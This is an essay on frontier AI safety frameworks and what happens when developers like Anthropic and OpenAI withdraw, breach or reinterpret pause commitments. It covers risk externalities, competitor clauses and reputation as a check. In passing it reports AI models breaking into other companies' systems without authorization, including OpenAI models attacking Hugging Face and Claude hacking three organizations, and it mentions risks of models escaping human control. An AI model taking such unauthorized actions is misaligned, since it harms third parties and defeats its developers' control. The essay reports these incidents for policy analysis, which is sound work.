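# When an AI developer drops a safety commitment: how institutions can respond to risk shifted onto others

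## Safety commitments and who bears the risk when they are dropped

A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something specific to limit risk. Developers here are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The risks are severe, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of these companies publish their commitments on severe risks in a single document called a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company can usually change commitments it wrote itself.

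The typical safety commitment is a conditional rule. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. In the paper's main example, the capability is coaching a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching, and it must keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not release the model or even store it. These rules appeal partly because people who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades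 away can agree to the same one, since it requires little beyond testing until a model nears the specified capability.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one for cyberattacks, with two thresholds. A model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model counts as Critical if, among other tests, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

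The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that fell short of its newly tightened security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical designation, disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The commitment therefore had some effect on what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also wrote the standard and decided when it had met it. The company had stated in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI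 was still rewriting the document on August 18, eleven days after the Astra announcement.

### From the White House pledges to the safety frameworks

The first widely shared set of promises was the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023. In six of the eight commitments, companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities with internal and external "red teams" (testers who play the attacker), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other two concerned research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's current best. None of the eight required a company to stop developing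 or releasing models. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Outside researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept them.

Individual companies made the first promises to stop. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. According to the Carnegie Endowment, both provided for a pause if the required safeguards were not ready. A wider group of companies made such a promise together in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable,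 to explain how it would keep risk below them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep risk below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. However, the signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided they tell the public and give reasons.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what followed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve developers had published frameworks. Nine of these frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google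 DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) include both. All twelve provide for revision. Six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on METR's list, ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. In California, for example, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they still choose most of what the framework contains.

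### Withdrawal, breach and reinterpretation

A developer withdraws a commitment when it changes the text so that it binds less or not at all. OpenAI's 2025 revision contains a modest example. The earlier version tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behavior, as one of four risk categories, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigations. The new version dropped persuasion from these categories. OpenAI recorded the change in the document's change log and explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage policies would deal with it instead. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its pause commitment is a much larger case.

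A developer breaches a commitment when it leaves the text in place but acts against it. If METR's list is complete, the six companies that promised a framework by February 2025 and did not publish one are in breach of the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, critics argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) that an internal model seemed to have already met the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. If so, OpenAI was required to put that level's safeguards in place before continuing. This allegation is harder to settle because the critics did not have the company's test results.

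Reinterpretation falls between the two. The developer keeps the words of a commitment but gives them a narrower meaning. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. For High models, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, which occurs when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

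OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It said its tests had found no such autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The disputed phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. This supports the Midas Project's position, though a reader could fairly take the description of the risk as a guide to when the safeguard matters. OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

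A safety framework can also allow a developer to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI used this clause as written, people outside the company could end up with less protection even though OpenAI had not withdrawn or breached any commitment.

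These distinctions matter because most enforcement tools rely on a regulator, court or customer comparing what the developer did with what it had promised. This works after a breach because the promise still stands, but if the developer withdraws the promise before acting, its conduct matches the new text. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made this point to Nolan when he described how little SB 53 requires. By his account, a developer can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it. A company that wants to avoid a penalty therefore has good reason to revise its plan before it acts. Addressing withdrawals requires tools that restrict the revision itself or apply regardless of what the developer has promised.

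### Risk as an externality

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on someone other than the one who decides on it. The standard example is factory smoke that drifts over a neighboring town. Releasing a dangerous AI model can also create an externality. Suppose that a release earns the developer $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to other people. Harm of that size counts as severe under OpenAI's framework, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose also that the developer has $50 billion in assets and that courts would make it pay until nothing was left.

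| Invented example | For the developer | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | +$2bn | +$2bn |
| Expected loss | −$0.5bn (1% of $50bn) | −$5bn (1% of $500bn) |
| Net value | +$1.5bn | −$3bn |

The developer cannot lose more than it has, so its calculation leaves out the other $450 billion of possible harm. With these figures, the release is a bad bet for everyone together once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.4%, but for the developer only once it exceeds 4%. Between those figures, a developer that considers only its own gains and losses will go ahead.

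If a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, it removes $4.5 billion of expected harm and is well worth buying overall. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $0.45 billion, so the developer would lose money by buying it. A safety commitment is, in effect, a promise to buy it anyway. When the developer drops that promise, it saves $1 billion and other people take on most of the extra risk.

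The example leaves out the gains to customers, who may benefit far more from a model than they pay for it. If those gains came to more than $3 billion, the release would be worthwhile for everyone together even without the safeguard. Also, no one can measure a 1% chance of an event that has never happened, so a developer and its critics can disagree about whether releasing the same model is worthwhile. But whatever the exact figures, the gap between the two columns appears whenever the possible harm is larger than what the developer could pay.

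### Who the third parties are

A third party is anyone other than the developer who bears a risk from an AI system without having agreed to it. Paying users are mostly in a different position, since they chose the product and accepted its terms. A third party may be able to press a developer through a contract with it, a vote for the government that regulates it, or a claim in court. The table shows the usual position, which varies with local law.

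| Third party | Contract | Vote | Claim in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' contacts, whose messages or data an AI system handles | No | Only if they live in the developer's country | Possible after an injury, if they can trace it to the model |
| Other companies | Sometimes, as customers or suppliers | No, though they can lobby | The strongest, with a loss they can document and money to sue |
| The public in the developer's country | Not for this risk | Yes | Weak where harm is widely spread, and rarely any for risk alone |
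| People in other countries | No | No | Uncertain, since they need a court with power over the developer |

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model*, 2026). A company whose systems were broken into can at least show a court what happened to it. But a member of the public who faces a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe has no injury to show until the catastrophe happens, and by then the developer may be unable to pay.

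In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) tests for this kind of exposure by asking whether people keep a practical ability to challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. Rost rated the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing as "strained" on that test, because defendants cannot inspect the software and can only appeal in the ordinary way. The rating is one analyst's judgment. Defendants still have a judge and a right of appeal, which people in another country lack when a developer rewrites its framework and their risk rises.

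There are five competing views on what should happen when a developer drops a safety commitment. Some people would accept the withdrawal, arguing that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. Others would rely on reputation, expecting customers, employees, investors and the press to punish a developer that breaks its word. A third group wants the law to hold developers to what they told the public. A fourth cares less about the promise than about the harm, and would use liability and insurance to make the developer pay for it. A fifth wants governments to bind every developer to the same requirements, so that no company could escape them by changing its own policy.

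## The case for letting a developer withdraw when rivals do not follow

The case for accepting a withdrawal comes mostly from one company's experience. Anthropic made the first pause commitment in September 2023 and removed it in February 2026, reasoning that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while others carry on.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

The original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards. ASL-3, for example, was aimed mainly at people with limited resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters that block dangerous answers and better protection of the model's weights. Announcing the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left ASL-4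 and above mostly undefined. Under the pause commitment, which covered every level, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception from the start. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2, in October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards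 if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The pause commitment was therefore conditional on paper for its last sixteen months, although many people took it to be unconditional.

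Anthropic also loosened other requirements. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2 extended the interval to six months. Version 2.2, of May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this and that the biological threat came from large numbers of ordinary users. Eight days later, it announced that it was activating ASL-3. Anthropic recorded both of these small withdrawals.

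Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
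| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival's conduct triggers the exception | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Security that could stop theft by state-backed attackers | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A written case that misalignment risk is acceptable | Required once a model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | No longer required at that level |
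| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, nonbinding goals |
| Account of overall risk | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic gave up stronger safeguards that it had promised for later. It did not lower any safeguard then in use, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis. The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ clearly for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that an attack with such weapons has not become significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to resist state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength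 to more uses, work out the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments.

The new Risk Reports cover every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Each report must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. A report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable if it could compress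 two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic also set out how it would respond to rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and some are less careful than others, or nobody can tell how careful they are. Williams and Freund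 describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and lower it if rivals fell short, but now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause in other situations too, which it had always been free to do, and in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 cut the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also clarified that Anthropic would not consider the "highly capable" threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research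 dramatically but overall progress stayed constant because other factors slowed it. The same threshold determines when the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review apply, so Anthropic's reading of it decides whether either takes effect.

### Why Anthropic's leaders wanted the change

In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

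Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a much longer defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began by explaining that Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach capabilities that, under the old policy, implied protecting them from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research institute, had described its own strictest security standard as currently impossible.

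He then asked what such a pause would achieve if only Anthropic took it. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic's policy likewise argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence events.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because a developer can be in what he calls a "grey zone", unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that stopped work on evidence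 like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

His other argument is about honesty inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down by itself, a great sacrifice with little visible public benefit. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He expects people to assess risk more candidly when a high estimate does not automatically force their company to halt.

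### How well the premises hold up

Whether a developer loses its lead by pausing alone depends on how long it pauses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese models at a year at most, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, a pause of several years would cost Anthropic its position, but a pause of several weeks probably would not. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a better reason to drop an open-ended promise to pause than to have no general promise at all. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed period whenever its safeguards fell short.

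Losing the lead also harms the public only if Anthropic is safer than the companies that would overtake it, and by enough to outweigh the risk from its own models. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this, because any developer can believe the same about itself and because it has a financial interest in the answer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that readers were ignoring how much the company's leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing. Anthropic did list in November 2026, and its value reached $2 trillion on the first day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its caution has not prevented harm to third parties either. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, had hacked three organizations. None of this refutes Karnofsky, but it is a good reason not to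 leave the comparison with rivals to Anthropic.

The danger from rivals does not by itself explain why Anthropic removed the commitment. The 2024 exception already allowed it to proceed if a less careful developer reached a threshold, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not arisen. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic may now cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else has. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception, and said this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and because invoking the exception at the last moment would teach other companies that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

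So the case for removal depends heavily on the claim that thresholds with burdensome consequences distort a company's judgment. Some evidence supports this beyond Karnofsky's word. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Such a subjective judgment is easy to bias when wrongly concluding that a model has crossed the threshold would burden the company. However, Anthropic had activated ASL-3 without being sure that its model required it, and called the burden reasonable. The temptation to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold therefore seems to grow with the burden that crossing it would impose.

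Instead of removing the consequence, a developer could address that temptation by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and that few organizations have both the expertise and the independence to do it. This was a real obstacle in early 2026. But the rewrite did not remove the temptation, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and deciding that it is can still oblige the company to delay.

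Later events have weakened the claim that nobody would heed a pause more than the other arguments for letting a developer withdraw. Karnofsky described the politics of February 2026 and said they could change. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September Google joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing break-ins by its models, and that the incidents widened support for calls for caution. A company that paused in the autumn of 2026 could point to actual break-ins, which are much easier to understand than an ambiguous laboratory trial.

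Softer goals may also move a company less than the old requirements did. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build filters that resist "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), which required the cooperation of many busy teams. He believes the pressure came mainly from a public goal that leaders supported, and much less from the threat of a pause. Both were present at the time, so this episode cannot show which mattered more. By April 2026 Anthropic had completed two of its Roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Neither is a hard test of softer goals, since a company can launch a project without finding out whether it works.

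### Clauses that let developers match a careless rival

Like Anthropic, other developers have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied provisions of this kind in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed and requires the company to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allowed itself weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft compares its models with the tools and information already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model adds to what public research and existing tools provide.

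Meta's wording goes furthest, because a model reaches the company's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, since an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their clauses by saying that a safeguard achieves little when a similar model is available without it. To rely on this argument, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. They know less about a rival's, and may mistake a safeguard they cannot see for one that does not exist. Commercial pressure also biases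 them toward concluding that they can relax their own safeguards.

Even with perfect information, the reasoning works only for certain dangers. If a terrorist wants help with a weapon and an unprotected model is already available, a second one adds no danger provided that the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, because models have different strengths. The reasoning fails for accidents and for models that escape human control. The harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people using unprotected models, even if a rival's model is just as bad. Each additional model is also another chance for an escape.

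An invented example shows how the steps add up. Suppose there are five developers, and each one's models have a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with full safeguards and a 1% chance with relaxed safeguards. The five risks are independent. One developer relaxes its safeguards to save money. The others then follow one at a time, each pointing out that its own step adds less than one percentage point to the risk.

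| Developers that have relaxed | Total chance of catastrophe per year | Added by the latest step | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 44% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 30% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.8 points | 23% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.8 points | 19% |

Every developer is right that its own step is small, yet the public's risk has risen almost fivefold. The last column shows why comparison with rivals does little to restrain developers. The more of them have already relaxed their safeguards, the smaller the next step looks beside the existing danger, and the easier it is to justify. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" dynamic, and also describe a faster version in which one defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective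 than the rival restricts how far it can follow, but developers still measure themselves against the least careful company.

The table would look very different for a single attacker who always finds the least protected model. The risk would jump when the first developer relaxed its safeguards, and the other four could then relax theirs without raising it further. Competitor clauses make sense in that case, but companies can also invoke them for accidents and loss of control, where each developer that relaxes adds to the risk.

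Anthropic's rewritten policy partly addresses this problem. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's own addition is small, and must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example, this would make the rise from 1% to 4.9% easier to see. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

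### The critics and GovAI's verdict

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old commitment no matter what. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, thanked the company for announcing the change openly and in advance, which he considered far better than quietly breaking the policy later. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who is prominent on LessWrong and who called the old policy unworkable and said it was right to abandon it. They object that Anthropic made a promise, benefited from it, and then treated it as if it had been a draft. Mowshowitz thinks the company should stop using the word "commitment" for statements it feels free to revise, and he considers "intending" more accurate.

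People disagree about how firm the promise was. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and another commenter on the LessWrong post says people made career decisions because of it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines could not move. Karnofsky has been the most consistent. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment recommended escape clauses for cases where a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further. He conceded that much of the original text and many staff statements made the commitments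 sound more ironclad than they were, and he called this poor judgment.

METR's original proposal for such policies had also included an exception for cases where rivals were reckless, but a developer that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who quotes the passage, would now tone down that language because he thinks the evidence will be too ambiguous to support it. Chris Painter of METR read the rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the public reports but worried that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

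Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but viewed it more favorably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception (which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk), or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

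Their approval came with reservations. They wrote that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies may use its example to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, the company should be pressing harder for regulation. This is a fair test of sincerity, because a developer that says it can stop only under common rules should be working to get them adopted.

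### Restraint without a binding promise

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead in nearly every case. He said he would change his mind if the company paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. He put more hope in stands that a company takes in the moment, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, than in promises about the future. There were several cases of such voluntary restraint in the second half of 2026.

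OpenAI reported that it paused training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026). It also restricted Astra in August. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. Anthropic paused some training over the summer after the incidents involving Claude. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios added that neither company was stopping.

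On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if the safety work was not satisfactory by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company was using the time to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models and planned to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly, although Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

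These episodes support the defenders of withdrawal in one respect. Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to do so, with no rule requiring it and with rivals close behind. But the delay also weakens their claim that a developer cannot pause alone, at least for a pause of this length.

How much the public gained is less clear. Amodei described six weeks as substantial, given how close the companies are, but that measures what Anthropic gives up in the race. Outsiders benefit from the extra safety work on Anthropic's model, but they gain little time because rivals that keep going can reach the same dangerous capabilities on their original schedule. A few weeks earlier, WPXI reported, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, so even with the delay the company may be advancing faster than it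 was in 2025. Third parties therefore cannot rely on such pauses for protection, even when the pauses are sincere.

Outsiders also have no way to predict or check ad hoc slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's slowdowns that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic had argued in June that a wider pause would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. He told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

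Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But WPXI reported that he also called in the November essay for slowing development by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This proposal is similar to the rule Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

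## The case for relying on reputation

A company may keep a promise that no court would enforce because it wants people to go on trusting it. Klein and Leffler worked out when this motive is strong enough in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Customers pay extra to a seller they trust, and the seller loses that income once they discover it has cheated them. It keeps its word if the present value of the future profit it would lose exceeds what it would gain by cheating. In Klein and Leffler's account, that profit comes from a price well above the cost of production, so a firm in a price war has little to lose by cheating.

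Suppose that dropping a safeguard saves a developer $1 billion, and that its reputation for care earns it an extra $300 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that income forever costs $3 billion in today's money, so the developer should keep the safeguard. If customers forgive it after two years, the loss is only about $0.5 billion and dropping the safeguard pays. Dropping it also pays if the loss would be permanent but customers have less than a one in three chance of noticing.

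Reputation works only if people learn that a developer has changed or broken a promise, agree that this was a breach or a weakening, and care about it. They must also be able to take their business, labor, money or cooperation elsewhere. Campaigners help people learn of such changes by listing companies' inconsistent statements, as ControlAI does in *Artificial Guarantees*. Agreement is harder to reach when a promise is vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave only five of sixteen companies the point for reporting safety evaluations, and recommended that future commitments be clearly defined and publicly verifiable.

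### What happens when users stop checking

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) uses game theory to test whether bad publicity alone could make developers careful. It simulates developers that choose between safe and unsafe products. Users can pay for a news outlet that investigates developers, follow a free one that guesses, or ignore the news and adopt every product or none.

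If every user follows an outlet that is right 90% of the time, a safe developer wins 90% of them and an unsafe one wins 10%. Safety then pays if it costs less than 80% of the revenue from full adoption. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, safety pays only if it costs less than 20% of that revenue.

In the simulations, good reporting often led to safe products, but users then stopped paying for it and adopted every product. Unsafe developers returned until users started checking again. From 38.6% of the starting points, the population ended up with only unsafe products and no users. In a version where players occasionally tried a new strategy at random, they escaped that state.

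Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. Their payoffs show why checking less is risky. Suppose a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its product, safety costs it 1 each time, and there are ten rounds with no fines. A safe developer earns 3 a round. An unsafe developer earns 4 a round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.4 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. The paper found that safe, widely used systems emerged only when penalties exceeded the extra cost of safety and users were able to check at least occasionally. This is less encouraging than the media model, since it implies that reputation needs help from fines or liability. Both models also cover only harm to users, who at least have a selfish reason to check.

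### Who can punish a developer, and whether they do

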